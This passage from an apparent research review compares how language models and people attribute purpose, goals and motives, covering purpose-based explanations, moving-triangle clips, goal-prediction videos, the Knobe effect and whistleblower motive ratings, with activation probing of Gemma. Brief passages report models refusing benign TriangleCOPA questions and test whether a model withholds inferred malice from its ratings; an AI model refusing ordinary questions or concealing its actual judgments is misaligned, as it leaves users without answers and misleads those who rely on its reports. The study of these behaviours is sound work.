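The maker's intention affected GPT-4's judgments of the name about as much as it affected people's, and much less than the structure did. On the other two questions, the accidental origin lowered GPT-4's ratings more than people's. The result on the third question is interesting because the cloth, the stick and John's action are the same in both stories, and Jane's intention can't affect how dry the floor gets. But the effect is small, and a reader might reasonably suspect that an accidental mop holds together less well. On the second question,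 the accidental origin had no effect on GPT-4's judgments of function when the model had to answer yes or no. Musker and Pavlick also warn that models and people may use the rating scale differently.

The stories are also flawed, because even in the accidental mop story John sees "the object that Jane had made", according to the full texts in the earlier version of the study, *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023). That phrase restores part of the intention that the story was supposed to remove, so the true effect of the maker's intention could be larger than the one measured.

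The study also gives reason for caution about Zhang and colleagues' results, because it used the same version of GPT-3 as their three experiments. When that model gave yes-or-no answers about the object's name, an accidental origin lowered the score by 4.4 points and the wrong structure lowered it by 5.1. But changing the user's goal also lowered it by 4.4, and changing the user's action lowered it by 7, although neither changes what the object is. GPT-3 seems to have reacted strongly to almost any departure from the normal story, so a large effect of purpose in this model may not be specific to purpose.

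None of this shows that the model infers a designer where there is none. Mops have makers, so it is sensible to give the maker's intention some weight. To find a bias, researchers would have to write similar stories about natural objects, such as a hollow stone that collects rainwater, and see whether the model's judgments depend on someone having intended the stone to collect water.

### Sorting by purpose and explaining by purpose

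Biologists identify a heart largely by its function, pumping blood, but they explain how an individual heart formed by describing cells dividing and folding in an embryo. The two accounts are consistent because what a thing is and what produced it are separate questions. GPT-3 could likewise use "decomposes organic matter" to decide that a creature is a worm without treating decomposition as the reason worms exist. Joo and colleagues found a similar separation in people, whose judgments of what an object is for diverged from their judgments of why it looks as it does.

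People also sort things by purpose. In *Teleology and generics*, Rose, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared purposes with behavioural, biological and social properties, and found that changing a creature's purpose had the strongest effect on how people classified it. GPT-3's answers resemble that pattern, whatever produced them. They are weak evidence of an inherited bias toward seeing purpose where there is none, because a classification is not a claim about causes.

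The Gemini result doesn't show that the bias disappeared as models improved, because Kędra asked about explanations of traits, while Zhang and colleagues asked about category names. A current model might still sort chickens by their eggs, and GPT-3 might have preferred mechanisms if someone had asked it to choose between explanations. To measure a change over time, researchers would have to ask models of both generations the same questions.

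### The missing replication

No published study seems to have given Kelemen's true-or-false statements to a language model. This is surprising, since the human results are well known and each statement is a single sentence that a model can judge without pictures. *The human function compunction* (Kelemen and Rosset, 2009) used statements such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life".

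The method would need some changes. Liquin and Lombrozo's version has 100 statements: 30 unwarranted purpose-based explanations of nature, 10 more obviously false ones, 10 true ones, and 50 mechanistic explanations, some true and some false. A model that rejected every purpose-based explanation and judged every mechanistic one correctly would get 90 percent right with no false alarms, even though it could not tell good purpose-based explanations from bad ones. Using as many true purpose-based explanations as unwarranted ones would reveal this problem and let researchers estimate sensitivity and threshold separately. They should also match the statements for length and collect people's ratings of fit in advance.

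Time pressure has no exact counterpart in a model. The closest test is to compare the answers a model gives immediately with those it gives after writing out its reasoning. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* describes a precedent in which researchers used puzzles that invite a wrong first answer and could get ChatGPT and GPT-4 to avoid most of the errors. As in the human studies, errors on the control statements would show whether reasoning had corrected a default preference for purpose-based explanations or had made the model more accurate overall.

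The control statements are essential because the human finding is less clear than it first appeared. When Liquin and Lombrozo repeated the test online, people under time pressure accepted more unwarranted purposes, but their errors on control statements also rose, from 10 to 20 percent, and the two effects did not differ reliably. People with plenty of time were also more influenced by fit, such as how well oxygen suits breathing. Reasoning might therefore make a model worse on some items, if it used the extra steps to assess fit. A model's immediate answer also differs from a person's hurried one. The textbook explanation may have been so common in the training data that the model gives it first, in which case reasoning would have nothing to correct.

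A larger difficulty is that the test is probably in the models' training data. Papers in this field print sample statements and identify the ones science does not support. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that the models could recall items accurately, apply the scoring rules, and even adjust their answers to reach a target score. Kelemen's statements are less famous than those questionnaires, so models may have learned them less well. But a model that recognised them could reject the purpose-based explanations because it had learned that they were the wrong answers, or accept them because it had learned that people do. In either case, its score would be weak evidence of how it explains things outside the test.

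Researchers could test whether a model is relying on memorized answers by using three sets of statements: the originals, the same claims reworded, and new claims about things that do not appear in the published lists. The stated purposes would need to fit equally well in all three sets. If a model rejected the original purposes but accepted the new ones, memorization would be the likely explanation. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) made a similar comparison for tests of reasoning about other minds, and found that small changes to the published stories were enough to make models fail.

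Invented items like Kędra's offer further protection, but only if they are new, and yugrens and their paws have been in print since 2018. The items also shouldn't be pure nonsense. When Liquin and Lombrozo replaced the paws with "gleebling loozoids", people's ratings of fit became idiosyncratic, because nobody could tell what a loozoid was. A better item would describe an ordinary property of an unfamiliar thing, such as ridges in the ice of an invented moon, state how the ridges formed, and then ask whether they are there to keep the wind from wearing the ice away. The new items would have to stay private until testing ended. The 2023 paper on altered stories has a footnote in which its author apologises for "shooting future researchers in the foot", presumably because the altered stories would end up in training data too.

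## Tests with moving shapes

Films of moving shapes avoid one weakness of written tests, whose wording can suggest a purpose. But a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images or video as input) has to make out the movement before it can read any intention into it. If it describes a chase as two triangles drifting about, it may have missed the chase, or seen it and left the intention out. In the most direct test so far, compared with people, current models read less intention into clips meant to show it and somewhat more into clips of aimless motion.

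### The triangle clips

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine models the twelve Frith-Happé triangle clips. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who tested GPT-3.) Each clip lasted about 20 seconds, and the models received it as 16 evenly spaced frames, numbered and arranged in a single four-by-four picture, rather than as video. The prompt was to describe what happens in the animation, with no mention of minds or the three conditions. Three smaller models then scored every description on the 0-to-5 intentionality scale.

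The table compares the averages with those of three groups of people. The typical adults come from a 2002 study by Fulvia Castelli and colleagues. The two student groups come from *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*, which called the triangles "Figure X" and "Figure Y" for one group and "Mr. X" and "Mr. Y" for the other.

| Group | Mental interaction | Goal-directed | Random |
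|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adults | 4.3 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 46 students, "Figure X" | 3.89 | 2.24 | 0.41 |
| 42 students, "Mr. X" | 4.08 | 2.51 | 1.20 |
| Nine models | 2.31 | 1.97 | 0.92 |

Two of the figures for typical adults are estimates. Zhang and colleagues print the human average only for the mental-interaction clips. For the other conditions, they give distances between the models and the human average on a plane whose axes are intentionality and appropriateness. Working backwards from several of these distances gives human intentionality scores of about 2.4 and 0.5.

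The score on the random clips matters most here because it measures false alarms. The models' 0.92 is nearly twice the typical adults' score and above the range of 0.12 to 0.47 that *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* gives for earlier studies. The models scored lower than people on the mental-interaction clips but higher on the random ones. A higher threshold for reporting intention can't explain this by itself, because it would lower the models' scores in every condition. The difference between those two conditions was 1.39 points for the models and 3.8 for typical adults, so the models mainly have lower sensitivity. They may also have a slightly higher threshold, since their scores are lower overall, but averages on a six-point scale aren't enough to calculate d′ or c.

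The average also hides large differences between models. The nine models' scores on the random clips, calculated from the same distances, average 0.92, which matches the published figure.

| | Mental interaction | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 | 0.58 | 2.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.92 | 0.75 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.92 | 0.92 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
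| Kimi K2.6 | 1.83 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Typical adults | 4.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

None of the models separated the two kinds of clip as well as people do. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also read about three times as much intention into random motion as typical adults do, which is a stronger form of the human bias. Grok 4.3 reported very little intention in either kind of clip, possibly because it has a high threshold for reporting intention or because it could not follow the movement. Each condition had only four clips, so small differences between models mean little.

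Zhang and colleagues emphasise that, on the mental-interaction clips, the models' average is closer to that of autistic adults, who scored 2.9 for intentionality, than to that of typical adults. They present this as a description, not a diagnosis, and a similar average does not imply a similar cause. The comparison also depends on the appropriateness scores, which may not be comparable between people and models. On the random clips, the models averaged 2.57 out of 3 for appropriateness, while the distances imply about 1.8 for typical adults, even though the models' answers attributed more intention to the shapes.

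### Stills, reversed clips and model judges

The most obvious objection is that a grid of stills is a poor substitute for a film. Zhang and colleagues chose the grid after comparing eight formats with real video, using three clips and one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is not among the nine in the main test. Descriptions based on the grid received scores 85.8 percent similar to those based on video, but this is only weak support for the grid. For sharper versions of the same 16 frames, the figure was 48.2 percent. There is no obvious reason why clearer pictures would make a model's answers less like its answers to video, so the comparison is probably noisy. A close match to video also wouldn't show that the model reads the grid correctly, because it may misread video too.

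People score the mental-interaction clips highest for intention, the goal-directed clips next and the random clips lowest. With frame numbers, the median scores of five of the nine models followed this order, up from none without them. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, the improvement came entirely from lower scores on the goal-directed and random clips, so these models had scored intention too high partly because they failed to work out the order of the pictures. The overall average on the mental-interaction clips hardly changed (2.25 without numbers, 2.31 with them).

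Two further checks used four of the models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. In one, the frames ran backwards but were still numbered 1 to 16. In the other, the models saw a single frame from the middle of the clip and were told that it came from a short silent animation.

| Input | Mental interaction | Goal-directed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 frames in order | 2.65 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
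| 16 frames reversed | 2.56 | 1.96 | 0.81 |
| One frame | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1.48 |

The single frame contains no movement, so the scores in the last row roughly show how much intention the models attribute when they have almost no evidence. They attribute a fair amount, and less when they see more frames of a random clip. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models are generally reluctant to see agents, although the request to describe what happens may itself have been a leading prompt.

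Zhang and colleagues read the reversed result as a sign that the models are largely insensitive to the direction of time and recognise patterns of motion instead. The intentionality scores alone are weak evidence for that, because people also told stories about human actions when Heider and Simmel ran their film backwards, and the reversed triangle clips have no human scores. The appropriateness scores are stronger evidence. A description of a reversed clip should fit the original script less well, but the score for the mental-interaction clips fell only from 1.08 to 1.06. The models had probably captured little of the sequence in the original clips either. Each model described each clip only once in these two checks.

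The judges are another possible source of error. Like Castelli's human raters, they knew the condition of every clip and had a one-sentence summary of its script, for example that the large triangle coaxes the small one out of a box. This information could have led them to score random clips lower and mental-interaction clips higher. That would make the models look more sensitive than they are, so it cannot explain the main result. An earlier version of the judges' instructions also included the score expected from people. Zhang and colleagues removed it because it made the comparison partly circular, and the average score for the mental-interaction clips fell from 2.46 to 2.31.

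The three judges had scored 14 published examples correctly, but no person scored any of the descriptions in the main test. If the judges were stricter than human raters, that would lower the models' scores on the mental-interaction clips, but also on the random clips, where the models scored higher than people. If the judges were inaccurate at the low end of the scale, that could explain part of the models' higher scores on the random clips. Having people score a few dozen of the descriptions would show whether the judges had either problem.

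The 0.4-point excess on random clips is also smaller than the effect of a wording change on people. Calling the triangles "Mr. X" and "Mr. Y" raised the students' score on random clips from 0.41 to 1.20, which is higher than the models' average. Testing models with both sets of names would show whether the names affect their scores as much.

The researchers' labels are also open to dispute. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of 'social' animations don't always square with researchers' labels* reports on brain scans in which activity in areas linked with social behaviour matched viewers' own judgments of which animations were social more often than it matched the experimenters' categories. The best baseline for a clip of random movement is therefore what people say about that same clip, and some may see it as social.

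### Predicting what a dog or a ball will do

Another kind of test uses predictions, so it needs no judges. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward found that infants treat a person's reach as directed at a particular object, but don't treat an inanimate thing's movement that way. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) adapted her method for adults and eight vision-language models.

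In the animate videos, an actor such as a girl or a dog enters from the bottom of the screen and goes to one of two objects. The screen turns grey, and the objects reappear with their places swapped. To predict what comes next, the viewer chooses between a picture of the actor going to the same object in its new place and a picture of the actor going to the same place, where the other object now is. In the inanimate videos, a swinging pendulum knocks a thing such as a ball towards one of the objects, and the viewer faces the same choice. The expected answer is the same object in the animate videos and the same place in the inanimate ones. Two hundred people watched one video each, and every model saw at most ten frames from each of the 200 videos.

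Treger and Ullman report accuracy in each condition. Choosing the same object amounts to saying that the actor has a goal, which is a hit if the actor is a dog and a false alarm if it is a ball. The last two columns give the sensitivity and threshold we calculated from the hit and false alarm rates.

| | Same object, animate actor | Same object, inanimate actor | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 19% | 1.55 | 0.10 |
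| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 2.21 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 1.61 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 1.20 | −0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −0.13 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −0.30 | 0.08 |

The last four models could not tell the two kinds of video apart, so their answers are not evidence of how they attribute goals. The other four could, and they differ mainly in how readily they attribute goals. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were almost equally good at telling the videos apart, but GPT-5.2 expected a ball to seek out its old companion object in 42 percent of the videos, more than twice as often as people did. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely made that mistake, but it also attributed no goal to most of the dogs and girls. Qwen 3.5 Plus did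 slightly better than people in both conditions, though neither difference was statistically reliable. These results do not suggest a bias that all capable models share.

GPT-5.2's false alarms could have causes other than a belief about balls. A model that picks the picture most like the end of the video, with the ball still beside the same object, will choose the same object whether or not the actor is alive. One that matches positions on the screen will choose the other object, and look as cautious as Claude Opus 4.6. Missing the pendulum could also lead to false alarms, since a ball that starts moving by itself looks more like an agent. The models gave a short explanation with each prediction, and sorting these by whether they mention a preference, a position or a push would help separate the possibilities.

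When asked directly, the models classified the actors as animate or inanimate with an average accuracy of 98 percent. Treger and Ullman conclude that most models, unlike infants, don't infer that an animate actor will pursue its goal. The classification accuracy rules out the possibility that the models couldn't tell a dog from a book, but they may still have lost track of which object had been on which side.

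### Failing to see and declining to attribute

A model cannot describe one triangle as coaxing another if it does not detect that the first keeps approaching while the second backs away. A purely geometric description therefore helps show whether models share the human habit of attributing intention only if the model detected this movement.

Models often fail to recognize what moving shapes depict. In *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) tested six models on clips in which a few moving dots mark the main joints of a human body. The models chose one of three labels for the action in each clip and, in a separate task, one of three intentions, so guessing would give 33 percent accuracy. They averaged 37 percent for actions and 38 percent for intentions when the clip showed one person, and 34 and 36 percent when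 it showed two. Human accuracy was about 93 percent, although only two people took the test.

The models did no worse on intentions than on actions, so their difficulty arose before they had to infer intention. In an earlier trial, models had mistaken walking figures for constellations or rotating lines. The models also received only eight consecutive frames of 128 by 128 pixels, so better input might change the result.

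Models also sometimes decline to attribute feelings or intentions to shapes, and both behaviors appeared in an older test, TriangleCOPA. It has 100 questions about short animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film, each with two possible answers. In a typical question, a circle runs by and pushes the small triangle, the big triangle chases it, and the model must choose whether the big triangle is angry or wants to say hello. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on the TriangleCOPA Benchmark* (Chemburkar, Feng and Gordon, 2024) tested several models on text versions of these questions. Some, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, refused to answer a number of them, and each refusal counted as an error. When the prompt told the models to treat the shapes as people, GPT-4V's score rose from 90 to 100, and that of Mixtral 8x7B, a text-only model, rose from 84 to 98. Some of the missing attributions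 were evidently due to reluctance that an instruction could remove.

When frames from the video replaced the written description, GPT-4V scored 64 and Llava-1.5, another vision-language model, scored 53, barely above the 50 expected from guessing. The instruction to treat the shapes as people was still there, so reluctance to do so is an unlikely cause of the low scores. When questioned further, both models often could not say where the shapes were in relation to each other or to the box. The questions may have been in some models' training data, which would inflate the written scores but not explain the gap. These models are long out of date, but the comparison between words and frames is still useful.

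That comparison is flawed, however, because much of the interpretation is already present in a text that says the big triangle "chases" the circle. GPT-4V's perfect score shows that it could explain a chase, but not whether it would have called the movement a chase.

In *PHASE*, a newer set of animations from *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two simulated trapezoids move around a walled space with objects and coloured landmarks, each pursuing one of 36 goals. From the movement alone, viewers had to name each trapezoid's goal and say whether the two were friendly, neutral or adversarial. On 100 test videos, people were right 78 percent of the time about goals and 89 percent about relations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on both, and had particular trouble when the two trapezoids pulled the same object towards different landmarks.

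Ying and colleagues also built a program, SIMPLE, that works from the exact paths of the shapes. It proposes a hypothesis h about the trapezoids' goals, their relation and their strength, simulates how they would then move, and compares the simulated path with the observed one:

P(h | path) ∝ P(path | h) × P(h)

The closer the two paths are, the more probable the hypothesis is. SIMPLE had no general training on text or video, but it was the most accurate model tested. Its goal judgments correlated with people's at 0.82, compared with less than 0.6 for Gemini. The paths therefore contain most of the information a viewer needs. Gemini's lower score could be due to poor vision or poor reasoning about physics, and Ying and colleagues suspect that its reasoning about physics plays a part.

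*PHASE* cannot reveal a bias towards seeing agents, though, because the prompt described the trapezoids to Gemini as "creatures" with objectives, and every available answer was a goal. Gemini could pick the wrong goal, but it could not make the mistake of seeing a goal where there was none. The closest error it could make would be to call two trapezoids friends or enemies when they were acting independently.

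Simple control questions are the easiest way to separate what a model sees in a scene from the purposes it attributes to the agent. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) used them in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, with still pictures of an astronaut crossing different terrains to collect care packages. They asked for the background colour and the number of packages before asking what the astronaut's route revealed about the value of the packages. Most of the models struggled to count the packages, so their poor answers about the astronaut's preferences are uninformative.

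The other half of the triangle study contains a good example of such a control. Zhang and colleagues also showed the nine models pictures of three blocks on a table. A partition hid one block from a figure on the far side, who asked for a block to be moved, such as the largest. In 78 percent of trials the models chose the block that the figure could not see. When nothing was hidden from the figure, each of the seven models that took the control version chose the right block at least 11 times out of 12, so these models could identify the blocks and compare their sizes. An equivalent control for the triangles would be to ask the models which triangle moved first, whether the two touched and whether the distance between them grew.

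A text version of the clips would go further, because it removes vision from the test. Recording two coordinates and an angle for each of the two triangles at sixteen moments gives 96 numbers. If a model's score with this text rises on the mental-interaction clips but not on the random ones, poor vision had been lowering its score. If both scores rise, the text has lowered its threshold for calling movement intentional. If neither score changes but the model answers the control questions correctly, it can follow the movement but either avoids calling it intentional or lacks whatever lets people infer intention from movement.

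A model may be as bad at picturing a path from coordinates as it is at following one in stills. Plain sentences are easier to read, but they are hard to write without implying intention, as Heider and Simmel's own list of scenes shows. Even "follows" suggests a purpose. A sentence such as "the large triangle moves left, behind the small one and at the same speed" avoids this, but readers might not recognise a chase in it. Researchers would need to give the same sentences to people first. If people find no chase in them either, a model's failure to mention one is not evidence that models differ from people.

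## Written tests of intention and motive

A story about people, unlike a film of triangles, clearly contains agents who can have intentions, so researchers can ask directly whether someone meant to do something, and why. When judging intention, models from 2023 mostly gave the human pattern of answers in an exaggerated form. When judging motive, ten later models attributed more concern for others, and less self-interest and malice, to a whistleblower than human readers did.

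### The chairman and the environment

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published two very short stories in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new program will increase profits. The program will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. Both times, the chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the predicted side effect follows.

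Of the people who read about the harm, 82 percent said the chairman had acted intentionally, compared with 23 percent of those who read about the help. The chairman's knowledge and indifference are the same in both stories, so the difference must come from the outcome. Large international teams have replicated this result, known as the Knobe effect. Some researchers think it is a bias, in which disapproval distorts a judgment that should concern only the chairman's state of mind, but Knobe has argued that it is not.

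In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) replicated eight studies in moral and legal psychology. For one of them, they gave Knobe's stories to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70b and collected 100 answers from each model. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 called the harm intentional and the help unintentional in every valid answer. Llama 2 showed a weaker effect, with an association between story and answer of 0.39, on a measure where 1 means the answers split perfectly by story and Knobe's original percentages would give about 0.59.

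The three uniform models exaggerated the effect of the outcome, but their answers are not evidence of a general readiness to see intention. They called the harm intentional more often than people did (100 percent against 82) and the help intentional less often (0 against 23). Averaged over the two stories, the models answered "intentional" half the time and people slightly more than half.

The judgments of intention did not simply follow from the judgments of blame, either. Claude 2.1's ratings of blame and praise for the chairman distinguished the two stories less than any other model's, yet its judgments of intention separated them perfectly. People blame the chairman for the harm far more readily than they praise him for the help. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5, an older model, assigned him "a lot of blame" for the harm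 in every run, but also "a lot of praise" for the help in 516 of 520 runs.

As with Kelemen's statements, the models may have been recalling the published result. Almeida and colleagues used fairly high temperatures, which make a model's answers more varied, but three of the four models still showed no variation. Recall would explain this, but so would a strong preference formed at the time of answering. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) examined a separate question, how fine-tuning affects the bias.

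### Why a doctor reported a colleague

A yes-or-no question about intention leaves out the motive. Whistleblowing is a good case for studying motives because people often have mixed feelings about it: the person who reports a fraud may be doing a duty, seeking an advantage or settling a score. The psychologist Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues wrote a story in which a physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for services she or he never provided. Another physician, Dr Bauer, finds out and does one of four things: tells nobody, or informs the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers then rate, from 1 to 6, how far they agree with twelve statements about Dr Bauer's motives, three for each of these:

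- duty, such as wanting to do the right thing
- concern for others, such as wanting to help or support them
- self-interest, such as wanting to gain an advantage
- malice, such as wanting to harm or humiliate others or make them look bad

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with two of Brotzeller's samples, of 125 and 742 people. The models ranked Dr Bauer's moral character across the four endings much as people did (correlations of 0.75 to 0.95), but they differed from people on motives. In the smaller sample, people rated a Dr Bauer who reported the fraud as no more concerned for others than one who kept quiet (−0.01 points), but more malicious (+0.66). All five models rated the one who reported as more concerned for others, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and their ratings of malice changed little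 or inconsistently.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) added Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, and four Claude models: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The table shows how far the models' average ratings were from people's when Dr Bauer reported the fraud. Each range covers the three ways of reporting it and, in the last two columns, also the different models.

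| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models | Five earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | −0.08 to +1.36 | within 0.4 either way; +0.47 to +1.21 for the newspaper | +0.37 to +2.14 |
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 | +0.59 to +2.40 |
| Self-interest | −1.24 to −0.87 | −1.46 to −0.10 | −1.89 to −0.56 |
| Malice | −0.97 to −0.47 | −1.71 to −0.08 | −2.35 to −0.69 |

The direction is the same for all ten models on every motive except duty, which people themselves already rated close to the top of the scale in the case where Dr Bauer went to the compliance office.

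Across all four endings, Wu and Dreher's five models attributed almost as much motive overall as people did, averaging about 0.04 points lower per motive. But they rated concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did and duty 0.70 higher, while rating self-interest 0.91 lower and malice 1.07 lower. A test that measured only the overall amount of motive would have missed these differences. This matters for the other tests of intention too, since a model can match people's rate of "intentional" answers and still attribute quite different aims to the person.

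When Dr Bauer stayed silent, Gemma rated all four motives lower than people did, including duty (by 0.37) and concern for others (by 0.85). Gemma therefore drew a sharper contrast than people did between the colleague who acts well and the one who doesn't. The three uniform models in Almeida and colleagues' study showed a similar pattern with the harmful and the helpful chairman.

It is hard to say whether people or the models are biased here, because Dr Bauer is fictional and the story gives no reason for his decision, so there is no correct answer. A careful reader could judge by what usually motivates whistleblowers, but the study has no data on that. Compared with those usual motives, people may be too suspicious, the models too generous, or both. The prompts also told the models to answer as a particular person would, for example an 18-year-old woman from Germany who is not a student.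 Their ratings may therefore reflect a mistaken picture of how the public judges whistleblowers more than their own reading of the story.

### Motives in free text

Rating scales suggest motives to readers, because someone who had never thought of malice still has to rate it. Brotzeller's first study avoided this by asking 201 people to explain in their own words why an insurance employee either reported colleagues who misled customers or kept quiet about them. Wu and Shi gave Gemma the same story and had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each of the four endings. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then sorted all the answers by motive without being told which came from people.

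Depending on the ending, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with 0 to 1 percent of Gemma's completions. In total, that was about 23 of 201 people and one of 400 completions.

Part of this gap could come from the length of the answers, since Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion, and a short answer has less room for a second motive. For two of the endings, Gemma mentioned far fewer motives of any kind than people did. But when the employee reported the matter internally, people and Gemma both averaged about 1.7 kinds of motive per answer, and malice still appeared in 11.8 percent of the human answers and in none of Gemma's. The coder's bias is also an unlikely cause because, although Claude models underrate malice, the same coder sorted both sets of answers.

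When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge against the colleagues, Gemma supplied the missing motive, malice, in 55 to 93 percent of completions. With a sentence of the same length about moving an armchair, the rate stayed at 0 to 7 percent. Nobody gave the grudge version to people, so Gemma may mention malice more often than they would.

The armchair sentence changed how often the completions mentioned other motives, even though the detail is irrelevant to them. For the internal report, the share that mentioned duty rose from 35 to 72 percent, and the share that mentioned self-interest fell from 44 to 6 percent. Gemma's completions still almost never mentioned malice, but their balance between duty, concern and self-interest in free text evidently depends on small features of the prompt.

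### Comparing activations with stated ratings

A model may give a low rating for malice because it detects little in the story. It may also detect some but leave it out of the answer, perhaps because post-training discouraged unkind remarks about people who report fraud. There is some precedent for the second explanation. In 2024, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* found that GPT models failed on stories about social blunders mainly because they avoided committing to a conclusion, not because they couldn't make the inference.

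Wu and Shi tried to separate the two explanations by looking inside Gemma. As a network processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the sum is high for texts with a certain property and low for the rest. The procedure went as follows:

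1. Wu and Shi wrote short texts about 70 everyday events, such as someone telling a landlord or a coach about a problem. Each event came in four versions, which differed only in the sentence that said why the person acted: duty, concern for others, self-interest or malice.
2. They trained one probe per motive to pick out the texts that stated it.
3. They gave Gemma the story about Dr Bauer with one of the twelve statements, and applied the matching probe at the point where the model was about to produce its rating.
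4. At the same point, they took the probability of each digit from 1 to 6 and calculated the average rating it implied.

To compare the two results, they put both on a common scale:

reading = (value for the story − value for opposite texts) / (value for motive texts − value for opposite texts)

A reading of 1 means that the story scores as high as texts that explicitly state the motive. A reading of 0 means that it scores the same as texts that state the opposite motive. The opposing pairs are duty and malice, and concern for others and self-interest. If the model were withholding something, its stated reading would be lower than its internal one. The table covers the two endings that Wu and Shi chose in advance for the test, with 200 simulated respondents for each.

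| Motive | Compliance office: internal | Compliance office: stated | Authorities: internal | Authorities: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Malice | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and malice, the internal and stated readings are both close to zero and do not differ reliably. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma's activations contain little malice that could be missing from its rating. For duty and concern for others, the stated readings are higher than the internal ones by 0.49 to 0.74. Gemma even rated Dr Bauer, whose motive the story never mentions, higher on duty than the people in texts that name duty as the reason.

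Wu and Shi checked that their probe could detect malice, since one that couldn't would also give a low reading. When the story said outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave him a reason for resentment raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the stated one by 0.20.

The same check worked less well for self-interest. A sentence that made the two doctors rivals for a position raised the model's stated reading by 0.50 but the probe's internal reading by only 0.03. The probe apparently misses self-interest that a story only implies, so its low reading for Dr Bauer is weaker evidence that the model registers no self-interest there.

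The malice result is also consistent with a little concealment. The stated readings were lower than the internal ones by 0.12 and 0.15, the direction expected from concealment, and both estimates lie at the edge of their 95 percent intervals (−0.12 to 0.06 and −0.15 to 0.06). Any concealment would still be small, because the internal readings never exceed 0.16 for these endings. When Dr Bauer went to the newspaper, the internal reading rose to 0.53 and the stated one to 0.46. People also rated malice highest for that ending.

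A model may not use a motive that can be found in its activations, so Wu and Shi tested this by changing the activations directly. They took the average difference between the activations for texts that state a motive and texts that state its opposite, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added the result just before the model answered. Adding 0.88 of the difference for malice raised the average malice rating to the human level, and 0.92 did the same for self-interest. The duty rating hardly moved until they had subtracted 0.8 of the difference, then fell steeply, to 0.80 points below the human level at full strength.

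No single change reproduced the human answers. Adding the malice direction also raised the model's ratings of self-interest and, oddly, of concern for others, which it already overrated. The directions therefore affect the ratings, but they don't each control a single motive.

Wu and Shi list several limits. A linear probe finds only information that lies along one direction in the activations, so a reading near zero doesn't prove that the model has no information about the motive. The readings also depend on which texts define zero, although the surplus of virtue appeared under all three definitions they tried and the difference for malice stayed small. They wrote the texts with help from a language model, though three volunteers later identified the intended motive in 98 percent of their judgments. The main limit is that they could look inside only one model, which has 12 billion parameters.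 The Claude models gave similar ratings, but these could have a different cause, and a comparison with Gemma's base model was uninformative. Wu received support from an Anthropic research program, but according to the paper, the company had no part in the design or analysis.

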